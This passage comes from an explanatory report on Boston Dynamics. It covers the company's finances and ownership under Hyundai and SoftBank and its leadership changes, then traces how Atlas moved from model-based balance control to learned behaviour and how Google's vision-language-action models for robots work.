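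Revenue for the early years is harder to trace. It had been growing since 2021 and reached 111.6 billion won ($83 million) in 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *A 10% Surge in a Day* (2026). In 2025 it rose by about a third to 150.1 billion won ($112 million). That equals the list price of about 1,500 Spot robots, though it also includes revenue from Stretch and other income.

Rosenberg had wanted revenue to cover expenses. Boston Dynamics' revenue covered about 20% of its costs in 2024 and 22% in 2025, if costs are estimated roughly as revenue plus the net loss. At that rate it would take decades to break even, though the rate could change because the company was spending heavily to get Atlas ready for production. Asia Business Daily quotes an analyst at Daishin Securities who attributes the results to limited sales and to investment in technology and mass production. About a third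 of the 2025 loss came in the last three months of the year, just before the company presented the product version of Atlas.

The published figures do not separate Atlas from Spot and Stretch, the two robots on sale. Without Atlas, Boston Dynamics might lose far less, or even come close to covering its costs.

### SoftBank's last shares

The deadline for a US listing passed in June 2025, which left SoftBank free to sell its remaining shares to Hyundai. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Inside Hyundai’s calculated silence on Boston Dynamics* (2025) then put their value at about 300 billion won, or $220 million, which is what 20% of Boston Dynamics had been worth at the 2021 valuation.

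The estimates rose over the following year. In June 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported a price of $325 million in *Hyundai to buy SoftBank’s last Boston Dynamics stake for $325m*. When SoftBank used its option to sell in July, Nam reported an estimate of about 500 billion won, roughly $370 million. Hyundai has not published the terms. 설 (2026), in *日 소프트뱅크, '보스턴다이나믹스' 지분 풋옵션 행사*, reported that the group's companies were obliged to buy the shares and had begun to work out how to divide them. In September, Reuters still described the purchase as a plan.

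These prices imply that Boston Dynamics is worth between $3.4 billion and $3.9 billion. Stockbrokers' estimates are at least about ten times as high. KSL's *Exclusive-IPO for humanoid robot maker Boston Dynamics unlikely in 2027, executive says* (2026), a Reuters report, cites market estimates of 50 to 100 trillion won, or $37 billion to $74 billion. IBK Securities expects a value of 141 trillion won by 2030, assuming revenue of nearly 11 trillion won that year, more than 70 times the 2025 figure.

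Another high estimate, Bizhankook's figure of about 30 trillion won for the company, rests on a mistake. Hyundai Glovis paid 89.1 billion won for new shares in 2025, and its stake rose from 10.95% to 11.25%. Bizhankook treated the payment as the price of the extra 0.3%, though it warned that this was a simple conversion. But when a company issues new shares, an existing owner has to buy some of them just to keep the same percentage. SoftBank bought none, and its stake fell from about 12.4% to 9.65%. If Glovis had also bought none, its stake would have fallen to about 8.5%. Its money therefore bought about 2.7% of the company, which implies a total value of 3.3 trillion won, or $2.4 billion.

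SoftBank's decision to sell its shares is weak evidence of what it thought Boston Dynamics was worth. At a broker valuation of 50 trillion won for the company, the shares would have been worth almost ten times what Hyundai was reportedly going to pay, but SoftBank may not have been free to keep them. 양 (2026) reports in *日 소뱅 보유 보스턴다이내믹스 9% 잔여지분 향방 주목* that Hyundai held a matching right to buy the shares if no listing took place, and that SoftBank was selling other holdings to concentrate on OpenAI.

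### The listing and Hyundai's patience

A stock-market listing would bring in outside money and put a public price on the company. Market watchers in 2025 expected one around 2027. In September 2026 a senior Hyundai executive, who asked not to be named, told Reuters that a 2027 listing "won't be easy". Boston Dynamics was still losing money and had not deployed Atlas at scale. An analyst at Meritz Securities thought 2029 or 2030 more likely. Hyundai told 송 that it had never set a date. That is consistent with the 2020 agreement, under which missing the deadline let SoftBank sell its shares but did not force Boston Dynamics to list.

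Chung has a personal reason to wait for a high price. His family controls the group through companies that own shares in one another, with Hyundai Mobis at the top, but he owns only 0.3% of Mobis. Analysts cited by Korea JoongAng Daily think he may need about 5 trillion won to buy another 10%, and they see his Boston Dynamics shares as one of the few ways to raise it. At the price reported for SoftBank's shares, his 22.5% of Boston Dynamics is worth about 1.2 trillion won. The company would have to be worth more than 22 trillion won for his stake to cover the full 5 trillion.

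Chung has personally spent about 800 billion won on Boston Dynamics, according to 신 (2026), in *지분율보다 '위험 부담'···정의선, 미래 로봇사업에 '운명' 묶었다*. This is more than the reported price of all SoftBank's remaining shares, so it presumably includes what he has paid since 2021. 신 reports that business circles see the investment as a sign of commitment, while some worry about a conflict of interest. As chair, Chung can influence how much the group's listed companies spend on a business of which he personally owns more than a fifth.

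Hyundai's patience is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary owner would have tolerated. Hyundai also plans to use Atlas in its own factories from 2028, so it may save money there even if outside sales are slow. It has kept expanding Boston Dynamics. In June 2026, Boston Dynamics (2026) announced a $100 million research and manufacturing centre in Waltham and said it expected to create 1,250 jobs by 2033, which would more than double its workforce.

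### Changes of chief executive

Raibert ran Boston Dynamics until 2019, when Robert Playter succeeded him. Playter had done his doctorate in Raibert's Leg Laboratory and had been with the company since 1994. The company put Spot on general sale and introduced Stretch and the electric Atlas while he was in charge. He stepped down in February 2026, and Amanda McMaster, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive.

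Scott Kuindersma, who led robotics research and had long worked on Atlas, announced his departure in the same month as Playter. Pearl writes that the news site Semafor reported a "C-suite exodus" in May. According to *波士顿动力，等来救兵？* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, former employees told Semafor that the board was unhappy about the company's shrinking lead over competitors and wanted it to deliver a usable humanoid to Hyundai sooner. People who have just left a company are not neutral, but if they are right, Hyundai's board had reached the point that Rosenberg reached in 2015, though after several more years and with a humanoid much closer to use.

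Rohit Prasad took over as chief executive on 7 October 2026. KSL's *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO*, another Reuters report, says the company valued his experience of turning AI advances into commercial success. In 12 years at Amazon, he helped turn the voice assistant Alexa from a research project into a mass-market product and later led work on the Nova AI models. He is the first permanent chief executive not to come from Raibert's laboratory. 황 (2026), in *현대차 로봇사업 '수익화' 시동 첫 단추*, describes his task as making humanoids a commercial success and turning that into profit.

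### Was Google wrong to sell?

Boston Dynamics began leasing Spot three and a half years after Alphabet's executives doubted that it would have a marketable product in the next few years. Whether they were wrong depends on how long "a few years" is, but they were at least too pessimistic about Spot, which the company showed in public within three months. Google had paid for the early work on Spot but sold the company before the robot brought in any revenue.

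Raibert was only partly right, however. He had promised Google a consumer product, but Boston Dynamics released an industrial tool at the price of an expensive car, under an owner that wanted it to sell things. SoftBank's influence is hard to separate from Raibert's, since he was still in charge when the leases began. The robot might well have taken longer under Google, where managers on two coasts had already quarrelled over an electric quadruped.

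Rosenberg has been right about the money so far. Eleven years after his meeting, Boston Dynamics still does not come close to covering its costs. In the Korean opinion piece *구글도 못 푼 숙제···현대차 보스턴다이나믹스 미래* ("The homework even Google couldn't solve: the future of Hyundai's Boston Dynamics"), 권 (2026) argues that few people doubt the company's technology and that the problem is whether it can make a profit. But Rosenberg's test was severe for a company that was still inventing its main product. Alphabet was more patient with Waymo, its driverless-car company, which it kept funding through years of losses. It could have afforded to fund Boston Dynamics too if it had believed in legged robots as much as it believed in driverless cars.

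If Alphabet had kept Boston Dynamics and later sold it on SoftBank's terms, it would have received $880 million for a controlling stake and perhaps $325 million to $370 million for the rest. But it would have had to cover the losses from 2017 to mid-2021, most of which are unpublished, and forgo whatever SoftBank paid in 2017. The net gain or loss would have been small for a company of Alphabet's size. Losing the engineers and their humanoid just as AI models began to make such robots more useful would have mattered more. The 2026 partnership partly made up for this by giving DeepMind a fleet of Atlas robots to work with while Hyundai went on covering Boston Dynamics' losses.

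## The technical explanation: Atlas from programmed to learned behaviour

In the release announcing the DeepMind partnership, Boston Dynamics wrote that it had made public its plan for a commercial humanoid only in 2024, once it was clear that advances in AI had sped up the training of robots and their use in real jobs. If that is right, the robot Google owned could balance very well, but only specialists could program it, one behaviour at a time. This account fits Brin's recollection that the software had not been ready.

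The company had an obvious reason to credit AI in a release about an AI partnership. Robert Playter, then its chief executive, was more cautious in April 2024, when the plan was new. Asked in IEEE Spectrum's *Boston Dynamics’ Robert Playter on the New Atlas* what had taken so long, he replied that the company had wanted to be sure that it could build a humanoid for many different tasks and that it knew where industry would use one. He said nobody had yet proved that a humanoid could handle any one of a thousand different parts, and that AI would be "one of the tools" for doing so.

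### Balance as an equation

Atlas was hydraulic when Google owned Boston Dynamics, and the MIT team that entered one in the DARPA Robotics Challenge published much of its method for making the robot walk. Kuindersma, Permenter and Tedrake (2013), in *An Efficiently Solvable Quadratic Program for Stabilizing Dynamic Locomotion*, tested their controller on a simulated Atlas. Boston Dynamics wrote its own software, but both groups used model-based control, in which engineers write equations for the robot's body and its contact with the ground, and the controller uses them to compute the motion.

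The full equations of a humanoid are too complicated to solve several steps ahead while the robot is walking. MIT's controller therefore began with a much simpler robot, a single mass moving at a known height above the floor. It tracked one spot on the floor, the zero-moment point, where gravity and the robot's own acceleration cancel out so that the robot has no tendency to tip. The robot stays upright as long as this point lies under or between its feet. On level ground, with the mass at a constant height h, the point is at

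p = x − (h/g)·a

where x is the spot directly below the mass, a is the mass's horizontal acceleration and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the mass is 1 metre up and accelerates forward at 1 metre per second squared, the point moves back by about 10 cm. That could take it from the middle of a foot to the heel.

A footstep planner supplied a desired path for the point, p*(t), which ran from one foot to the next. The controller then looked for the body motion with the lowest cost:

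J = ∫ ‖p(t) − p*(t)‖² dt

The cost function is the squared distance between where the point is and where it should be, added up over the whole walk. The published version also weights the errors and adds a penalty for any error at the end. The model is so simple that MIT's software could plan a 10-metre walk in about a quarter of a second.

The controller then turned this plan into whole-body movements. A thousand times a second, it chose joint accelerations and foot forces that would reduce J while keeping the robot near a chosen posture. The solution had to obey the full equations of motion and stay within the limits of joint strength and friction. A foot can only push on the floor, and it slips if it pushes too far sideways. In about 97% of cases, the same limits applied as a thousandth of a second earlier, so the controller could reuse much of its previous calculation. The simulated Atlas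 walked over uneven ground, through knee-deep mud and while carrying a hose that the controller's equations did not include.

MIT's team later used the same approach on the real machine. *Optimization-based Locomotion Planning, Estimation, and Control Design for the Atlas Humanoid Robot* (Kuindersma, Deits and colleagues, 2015) describes a laser scanner that mapped the ground and an optimiser that assigned each footstep to a safe patch. A human pilot chose a starting point for each patch, and the software expanded the patch from there. The team received its Atlas in August 2013 and competed that December. It did most of the work in the paper between January and October 2014, and those ten months of expert labour went mainly into planning movements, walking and tracking the robot's position.

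### Movements from a library

Boston Dynamics later described its own method, model predictive control, in more detail. The controller measures the robot's state, predicts how it will change over a short period under various possible actions, picks the best action and repeats the process. Boston Dynamics' *Picking Up Momentum* explains that the main difficulty is choosing the right model, since a simple one misses important details and a complex one may take too long to compute. With Atlas, a wrong prediction usually means a fall. For its parkour and dance routines, the company used a very simple model that covered only the robot's overall centre of mass and inertia.

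The controller could calculate how hard to push on the ground, but people had to choose the movements. Boston Dynamics' *Flipping the Script with Atlas* describes a library of movements such as jumps, vaults and backflips. Engineers designed each one in advance with an optimisation program, then gave Atlas a rough map of the course that listed which stunt to do where. If someone moved a box half a metre to the side, Atlas would find it and jump onto it, but it stopped if the box was much further away. The controller could adapt a jump off a 40 cm platform to work from a 52 cm one, but it could not go from a fast jog into a backflip.

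These methods improved after Google sold the company. For a gymnastic routine in Boston Dynamics' *Atlas* (2019), new software turned high-level descriptions of the moves into motions the robot could perform. The company said this was significantly faster than its earlier method, and that the routine succeeded about 80% of the time. Boston Dynamics later expanded the controller's model to cover every joint and any object the robot was holding. Atlas could then jump while carrying a 7.5 kg plank, or spin and throw a 7.8 kg tool bag onto a scaffold. For the throw, engineers combined a jump from the library with a path for the bag, and the controller calculated how to do both at once.

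Handling objects this way still took a lot of preparation. Engineers had to give the controller an explicit model of the plank, which is practical for a rigid board but very hard for a rope or a tablecloth, whose shape keeps changing. They also had to write software to recognise each new object, choose where to grip it and plan for what might go wrong. Boston Dynamics has not published how long a typical task took, but Playter said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023 that he had first seen the natural walk he wanted from Atlas the year before, after 10 to 15 years of work that began with PETMAN.

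### Practice in simulation

By April 2024 Boston Dynamics had added reinforcement learning to model predictive control, according to its *Electric New Era for Atlas*. In reinforcement learning, a neural network takes in the robot's sensor readings and outputs commands for its joints. At first the commands are little better than random, and the simulated robot falls over. A program scores each attempt, for example by how closely the limbs follow a reference movement and whether the robot stays up. Training then adjusts the network so that commands that led to high scores become more likely.

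Both methods search for the motion with the best score, but at different times. Model predictive control searches while the robot is moving and has only a fraction of a second for each answer. Reinforcement learning searches beforehand, over hours of simulated practice, so on the robot the network only has to turn sensor readings into commands. Engineers still write a physical model, but they put it in the simulator, where it can be more detailed because it doesn't have to run in real time.

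No simulator matches the real world exactly, and a network may learn to depend on the simulator's errors. A common remedy is to vary the simulation so much that the real robot looks like one more variation. Boston Dynamics demonstrated this on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* the night before it announced the partnership. The correspondent, Bill Whitaker, did jumping jacks in a motion-capture suit, and the company used the recording as the reference movement. Atlas has a different build from Whitaker, so it had to learn its own way of matching him. According to The American Bazaar, more than 4,000 simulated copies practised for six hours, with slippery floors, slopes and stiff joints added. That amounts to almost three years of practice if each copy ran at normal speed.

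This was much faster than the 10 to 15 years for a natural walk, but the two figures are not comparable because Whitaker's jumping jacks were a single exercise on a mature robot with a good simulator, which the earlier work had helped to create. Atlas also fell while attempting a duck walk, according to The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics shows Atlas humanoid working at Georgia Hyundai plant* (2026). Scott Kuindersma, first author of the MIT papers and by then the company's head of robotics research, said his team loved such falls because they often revealed something new about the system.

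Raibert's Robotics and AI Institute worked with Boston Dynamics on reinforcement learning for Atlas in 2025. Boston Dynamics later tested the method on an experimental Atlas with wheels in place of feet. In a video released on 9 November 2026, the robot jumped, turned 360 degrees in the air and landed. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026) reports that engineers trained the movements in simulation and that the robot completed the jump on its first attempt. A library of movements for feet would have been little use on wheels, so the result is decent evidence that engineers can retrain a robot instead of redesigning its movements. But the company chose what to show, and it does not plan to sell the wheeled version.

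Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to manual tasks. An engineer can easily score a jumping jack, but scoring each moment of tying a knot is much harder, and simulators handle soft materials poorly. For these tasks, Boston Dynamics turned mostly to imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce what a person did.

### One network from many demonstrations

On 16 October 2024, Toyota Research Institute (2024) announced a partnership with Boston Dynamics to use the institute's "large behavior models" on Atlas. A large behaviour model is a single neural network trained on demonstrations of many tasks. Kuindersma led the project with Russ Tedrake of the Toyota institute, his co-author on MIT's walking controller. Both had written equations for Atlas in 2013 and were now training it from examples.

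The partners published results in August 2025. Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing* describes a four-step cycle. An operator steers the robot, real or simulated, through a task. Staff check and label the recordings. The team trains one network on the data from all the tasks, then tests it and uses the results to decide what to record next.

The operator wears a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras. Trackers follow the operator's hands, chest and feet, so Atlas steps and crouches when the operator does. The first version had no foot trackers, and Atlas had to stand in one place. That ruled out many jobs, such as picking things out of a tote on the floor, which takes a wide stance and bent knees.

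The trained network has 450 million parameters, which are numbers whose values are set during training. It takes in images from the head cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction in words. It predicts the next 48 actions, which cover 1.6 seconds at 30 actions per second. Atlas usually carries out the first 24 before the network makes a new prediction, so if a part slips just after a prediction, the robot may take most of a second to respond.

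The network produces these actions by a method called flow matching. During training, the software mixes random noise into recorded actions, and the network learns to turn the noisy versions back into real actions. On the robot, the network starts from pure noise and reshapes it into actions that suit the images and the instruction. This helps when people do a task in more than one way. If some operators reach round the left side of a box and others round the right, a network that averaged their movements would drive the hand into the box.

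The company calls the system "end-to-end" because one network maps camera images to actions. Those actions are mostly target positions for the hands, feet and torso, and the network sends them through the same interface as the operator's system, which Boston Dynamics built on model predictive control. Learning replaced the library of movements in this project, but model predictive control evidently still keeps Atlas on its feet.

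For the main test on the full robot, Atlas sorted parts for Spot in a workshop. It first took legs from a cart, folded them and put them on a shelf. Next, it pulled out a bin and put face plates in it. Finally, it turned round and moved the remaining parts from another bin to a truck. An uncut video shows one network doing all three stages. Each stage began with a new instruction in words, so the network did not have to plan the order. On a test stand with only the upper half of Atlas, another single network could tie a rope, turn over a barstool, spread a tablecloth and handle a 10 kg car tyre.

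Early versions could not cope when a part fell on the floor or a lid closed. The team recorded demonstrations of how to recover and retrained the network on them, and the robot learned to recover without any change to the algorithm. The team also found that the robot could work 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the operator had, with no significant loss of performance.

These results are hard to judge because the post does not give success rates or the number of demonstrations the network needed. A success rate was published for the 2019 gymnastics routine. Toyota Research Institute claimed that such models need fewer demonstrations as they get stronger, which would reduce the work of teaching new tasks, but the post lacks the figures to check this. From what the partners have published, the learned system can do a wider range of manual tasks with much less programming, but it is unknown whether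 it does them more reliably.

### An engine cover, two ways

In *Behind the scenes*, Oitzman (2025) reported on a company video of Atlas learning to sequence car parts, which means putting them in the order an assembly line will need them. For example, Atlas might have to lift a plastic engine cover out of a bin and slide it into a slot in a rack.

Under the old method, engineers would write software to recognise the cover and work out how it was lying in the bin. They would choose where to grip it and enter its weight and shape. They would then design the movements for bending, lifting, turning and inserting, which the controller would adjust to keep the robot balanced. They would also have to plan for failures, such as two covers stuck together or a slot that was already full. A cover for another engine might need new recognition software, new grip points and new plans for failures.

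Under the new method, an operator wearing a headset moves covers from bin to rack many times, with the covers in different positions, and also drops a few and picks them up again. Staff throw out the poor recordings, label the good ones and retrain the network. Atlas then does the job using camera images and an instruction in words. For a different cover, the operator records more demonstrations, but nobody writes new code. Boston Dynamics says programming such behaviours no longer takes an advanced degree and years of experience.

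This makes the work easier to hand over to people who are not roboticists, but recording still occupies the robot and the operator, and someone has to check the data. Mistakes are also harder to trace. An engineer can find and correct a wrong grip point in a program, but the usual fix for a network that grips badly is more data, which may not help.

Reliability may be the biggest remaining problem. In a discussion published by Boston Dynamics, one speaker said the company might still lack a really good way to reach the 99.7% reliability of today's factory lines. If that figure means the share of attempts that succeed, an Atlas that matched it would fail to place about one engine cover in 330.

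### From hydraulics to electric motors

The robot's body changed as much as its software. The hydraulic Atlas that MIT received in 2013 was 188 cm tall and weighed 155 kg without hands. Its power cable also carried distilled water to cool it. An upgrade in February 2015 let it run on a battery but added about 25 kg. Hydraulics also leak. Drives & Controls noted that fluid gushes out after several accidents in the machine's farewell video, and such leaks would be a nuisance on a factory floor.

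For years the company accepted these drawbacks because hydraulics gave Atlas the power to run and jump. Playter told IEEE Spectrum that work on Spot had shown that light electric motors could be strong and responsive enough. The company then developed more compact actuators, which drive the joints, for a humanoid. It retired the hydraulic Atlas in April 2024 and unveiled an electric one the same week. Playter said the new robot was stronger than the old one and, at most of its joints, stronger than an elite athlete. The prototype that *60 Minutes* filmed was 175 cm tall and weighed 91 kg, about half as much as the upgraded hydraulic machine.

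The electric Atlas can also turn its head, torso and limbs all the way round. CBS News' *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot* explains that no wires cross the rotating joints, so none can twist or wear out there. Atlas can therefore turn its upper body to face the other way without moving its feet. Each hand has three digits, one of which can swing round to act as a thumb. Sensors in the fingers measure touch, but operators still find it hard to control how firmly the robot grips.

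The product version of January 2026 is simpler in some ways. Its designers said in a Boston Dynamics webinar that two types of actuator drive the main joints, whereas older robots had many types. The left and right arms are the same part, as are the legs, so a factory can keep one spare arm for either side. Metal fins cool the actuators, and the robot's only fan is in its head. Atlas carries two batteries and changes them itself, one at a time, so it never has to switch off. The designers chose this because Hyundai wants robots that can work around the clock. They considered fast charging but found that a whole fleet would draw too much power.

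In January the head, which contains the main computer, was in its fifth version, and the designers expected at least two more before the robot shipped. The head has to be waterproof and survive a fall from 2 metres onto the edge of a table.

### Motors or AI?

One could argue that better hardware made a commercial Atlas possible and that AI gets too much of the credit. Chris Thorne, who leads the Atlas hardware team, came close to saying so in the webinar when he said "it's definitely the actuators that make this robot possible." He said they performed two to five times better than anything the company could buy, depending on the measure. Playter told CBS that software could advance quickly but reliable machines took time to build.

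The order of events also supports the hardware argument. Boston Dynamics announced the electric Atlas six months before its partnership with Toyota's institute and 16 months before the results. The most impressive evidence of Atlas learning manual work therefore came after the decision to sell a humanoid. AI may still have influenced that decision, since the company was already using reinforcement learning and could see what other laboratories were doing. But in April 2024 it was betting on what AI would soon make possible. It also noted that it was no longer one of the few companies working seriously on humanoids, so competition may have affected the timing.

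The better argument for AI is that it could lower the cost of teaching Atlas each new job. Playter told IEEE Spectrum that a single repetitive task would rarely justify such a complex robot. A humanoid therefore has to do many jobs to earn its price. Excellent motors would have made Atlas strong and quiet, but with the old software it would still have needed a team of engineers for every new part. A factory would usually have done better with a simpler robot built for one job, like Stretch.

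To be worth buying, Atlas needed good motors, but it also had to become cheaper to teach. The hardware and the learning also depend on each other. A robot that learns by trying things will fall, so it has to be tough and quick to repair. Thorne's team had to guess in 2026 what learned behaviours would be possible in 2028 and 2030, because a wrong guess could leave the robot without the hardware it needed.

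By 2026 the company's greater need was better AI. Koetsier's *Boston Dynamics*, an interview with Alberto Rodriguez, presents AI as the main bottleneck for humanoids. Rodriguez directs robot behaviour for Atlas, so he might be expected to think so, just as Thorne might be expected to credit the actuators. But the company's earlier plans are consistent with his view. In August 2025, Boston Dynamics and the Toyota institute listed vision-language-action models among their next steps, for longer tasks and more open-ended reasoning. Five months later, Boston Dynamics announced that it would develop such models with Google DeepMind.

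## The technical explanation: Google's robot models and how they work

Google was already training robots with neural networks before it sold Boston Dynamics. In March 2016, the month Bloomberg reported that the company was for sale, Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google described an experiment in which up to 14 robot arms tried about 800,000 times over two months to pick objects out of bins. A neural network learned from these attempts to predict from a camera image whether a gripper movement would end in a successful grasp. The arms kept checking the camera as they moved and corrected a bad approach. They failed about 18% of the time, compared with 34% for a version that chose a grasp once and did not check the camera again.

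### From grasping to language

The arms could pick things up, but people couldn't ask them for a particular object. Much of the work on that problem used machines from Everyday Robots, the Alphabet unit that grew out of Hans Peter Brondmo's team at X. The unit built a one-armed robot on wheels, and by 2021 more than 100 prototypes were doing chores such as wiping tables in Google's offices.

SayCan, a 2022 project, used a language model to choose a robot's next step. The robot had a library of several hundred skills, such as picking up a sponge. If someone said they had spilled a drink, the language model estimated how useful each skill would be, and another network estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at that skill from where it stood. The software multiplied the two estimates, ran the skill with the highest result and repeated the process. In a test of 101 instructions, SayCan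 chose a sensible sequence of steps for 84% and completed 74%. But the robot could only combine skills already in its library, much as Atlas could only combine its stored jumps and vaults.

RT-1, which Google released in December 2022, put all the skills into one network. Google trained it on about 130,000 demonstrations recorded on 13 robots over 17 months. It succeeded 97% of the time on more than 700 instructions from its training. RT-2 followed in July 2023, and the RT-2 paper introduced the term "vision-language-action model". Google took a model already trained on images and text from the web and trained it further on robot data. In situations that the robot data did not cover, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1. When asked for the extinct animal, it could pick up a toy dinosaur, although no demonstration had taught it about extinction.

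RT-2 still learned from one type of robot. For Open X-Embodiment, an October 2023 project, Google and more than 30 outside laboratories pooled over a million recordings from 22 types of robot. A version of RT-1 trained on the pooled data had an average success rate 50% higher than that of the models individual laboratories had developed for their own machines.

Alphabet closed Everyday Robots in February 2023 to save money, and moved some of its staff and technology to Google's research division. RT-1 had come out two months earlier and RT-2 came out five months later, so Alphabet stopped making these robots just as its models for them were improving quickly. This timing suggests that better AI was not enough to bring Google back to robotics. Alphabet kept the research, and DeepMind later worked with other companies' humanoids.

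### How a vision-language-action model works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. A vision-language model also cuts an image into small patches and turns them into lists of the same kind, so the network can relate any patch to any word. Training on a huge collection of pictures and text teaches the network what a banana looks like, what people call it in Spanish and that it bruises easily. This stage, called pretraining, does not require a robot.

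To make a VLA, engineers train the model further on demonstrations. Each one combines camera images and an instruction with the movements that a human operator made the robot perform. RT-2's designers wrote the movements as tokens too. They divided each quantity, such as how far the gripper moves forward, into 256 levels. If a movement a can range from a_min to a_max, its level is

k = round(255 × (a − a_min) / (a_max − a_min))

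With a range of −10 to +10 cm, for example, a move of 2 cm forward becomes level 153. The model predicts a short row of these numbers just as it would predict the next words of a sentence. This was a simple way to let a robot use what the model had learned from the web, but it was slow. The largest RT-2 model ran on remote servers and produced only one to three actions a second.

DeepMind's technical report *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a faster design that divides the work between two networks. The larger one, the backbone, runs in a data centre. It is a distilled version of Gemini Robotics-ER, meaning a smaller model trained to imitate the original. DeepMind reduced its response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. The smaller network, the decoder, runs on the robot's own computer and turns the backbone's output into movements.

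The system takes about 250 milliseconds to turn a camera image into actions. Each time, it produces a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, which the robot carries out at 50 per second. If it produced only one action each time, the robot would move in jerks, four times a second. The robot carries out 12 or 13 actions in 250 milliseconds, so a chunk needs to be at least about that long to keep the arms moving until the next one arrives.

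### From a sentence to a motor command

One of DeepMind's test instructions was "Put the top left green grapes into the right compartment of the grey box." The robot was ALOHA 2, which has two arms over a table and a two-fingered gripper on each arm.

The robot's computer sends the instruction and the latest camera images to the data centre. The backbone turns them into tokens and relates "top left green grapes" to the image patches that show the correct bunch. It has to interpret "right compartment" as a position inside the box, since "right" could also mean "correct". The backbone's output goes back to the robot, where the decoder computes a chunk of actions. Each action sets the next targets for the arms and grippers. The robot moves on to the next action every 20 milliseconds, and the electronics in each joint supply the current needed to reach that joint's target.

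The system processes new images as the gripper approaches the grapes. If the bunch has rolled a few centimetres, the next chunk sends the gripper to the new position. The network learned to reach, close the gripper and lift, in that order, from demonstrations in which operators did similar tasks, so engineers do not write separate steps for these movements.

DeepMind also gave the robot this instruction with typing errors and in Spanish. A model trained only on the robot demonstrations would have had no basis for linking *uvas verdes* to green grapes. When instructions were in a new language, the two competing models in the test failed completely, while Gemini Robotics made some progress. This is good evidence that Gemini Robotics uses knowledge from pretraining to control the robot's arms, although partial progress on a tabletop task falls far short of dependable work.

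A delay of 250 milliseconds is acceptable for arms fixed to a table, but it is too long for a robot that has to balance. In the one-mass model of Atlas, suppose that the robot has begun to tip and the zero-moment point stays where it is. Measured from that point, the mass's horizontal distance x then grows as

x(t) ≈ x₀ · e^(t/τ), where τ = √(h/g)

For a mass 1 metre up, τ is about 0.32 seconds, and the lean doubles roughly every 0.22 seconds. By the time a correction based on a 250-millisecond-old image arrived, the lean would have more than doubled. MIT's controller for Atlas, by comparison, updated its commands a thousand times a second. A humanoid with a large VLA therefore also needs a fast controller to keep its balance.

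### What the first version could do

Over 12 months, DeepMind recorded thousands of hours of demonstrations on a fleet of ALOHA 2 robots. It then compared Gemini Robotics with two other models trained on the same data. One was π0, an openly available VLA, which DeepMind rebuilt and retrained. The other was a diffusion policy, a smaller network that turns random noise into actions by a method closely related to the one used on Atlas. DeepMind chose the tasks and ran the trials, so the results call for some caution, but it gave the competing models a fair chance, since its retrained π0 performed better than the public version.

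Gemini Robotics attempted 20 short tasks, such as folding trousers and opening a glasses case. Without extra training, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of them. It was the only model to succeed at all on some of the hardest, including wrapping a wire around headphones, but it still had trouble threading a shoelace.

The researchers next gave the model between 2,000 and 5,000 demonstrations of each of six longer jobs, after which it succeeded 79% of the time on average. It packed a lunch box in all 20 trials, a job that took more than two minutes and included pushing bread into a plastic bag and zipping it shut. A copy trained on the same demonstrations, but without the varied robot data from the previous year, failed at every job. A robot maker that wanted one of these large models to do a long, delicate task would therefore need the broad training that DeepMind can supply before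 a few thousand recordings of the task would be enough.

The advantage was much smaller for simpler jobs. A diffusion model trained from scratch for a single job was competitive at scooping nuts or moving peas with tongs. It also runs on a local computer, without a data centre. A factory with one easy, unchanging task might reasonably choose the small model, or an ordinary programmed robot.

The case for the large model is stronger when the tasks keep changing. DeepMind took eight short steps from the longer jobs and retrained the model on at most 100 demonstrations of each, which an operator could record in 15 minutes to an hour. The model succeeded more than 70% of the time on seven of them. π0 did slightly better on two easy ones, drawing a card and pouring salad dressing, but did worse on the folding and packing. A 70% success rate would be useless on a production line, but reaching it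 took at most an hour of recording per task, which is little work compared with the programming that each new object once required on Atlas.

The same report helps to explain why Boston Dynamics wanted more than the ER model it had tried in 2025. An ER model can control a robot by writing code that calls simple functions, such as moving a gripper to a position or closing it. In simulation, Gemini Robotics-ER completed 53% of its tasks this way, about twice as many as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a real ALOHA robot, it completed only 25% and never folded a dress. When the researchers put ten demonstrations in its prompt, it averaged 65% and folded the dress in just over half of its attempts. The model was better at interpreting the scene than at controlling the robot because it could not place grasps precisely enough, whereas a VLA learns the movements directly.

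DeepMind also adapted the VLA to a pair of arms from the German manufacturer Franka and to Apollo, a humanoid made by DeepMind's partner Apptronik. The model averaged 63% on the Franka arms, and on Apollo it packed a lunch bag. On tasks like those in the training data, the adapted models did about as well as, or slightly better than, a diffusion policy built for one task. The Franka model handled changes to the objects or the background much better than the diffusion policy did. But each robot needed its own adapted copy, and DeepMind described these experiments as preliminary.

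### Planning and acting in version 1.5

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the technical report on the models DeepMind released that September, describes a system in which an ER model plans the robot's actions and a VLA carries them out. The ER model receives the person's request, breaks it into steps and passes them to the VLA one at a time in ordinary language. It uses the cameras to judge when each step is finished. It can also use other software. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* gives the example of sorting rubbish, for which the model first has to look up the local recycling rules online.

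Suppose someone asks a robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. With permission, the ER model checks the itinerary and the weather forecast, then instructs the VLA to pack a rain jacket. The VLA divides this task into steps of a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe. It can divide those steps further into written descriptions of movements, such as moving the gripper to the left. It then produces the numbers for the motors.

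This written reasoning turns one hard translation, from a long request to joint movements, into two easier ones. Pretraining has prepared the model to turn a request into simple sentences, so robot training only has to connect short sentences to movements. In DeepMind's tests, reasoning before moving clearly improved progress on jobs with several steps, such as sorting clothes by colour.

The text also lets people see what the robot is about to do. In one recording, Apollo was putting things in a white bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The next line of text was an instruction to pick up the bottle with the left hand, and Apollo did so. With Boston Dynamics' earlier network, Atlas could learn to recover only after the team had recorded demonstrations of recovery. DeepMind's training data may well have contained recoveries too, so the recording does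 not prove that reasoning alone produced Apollo's recovery.

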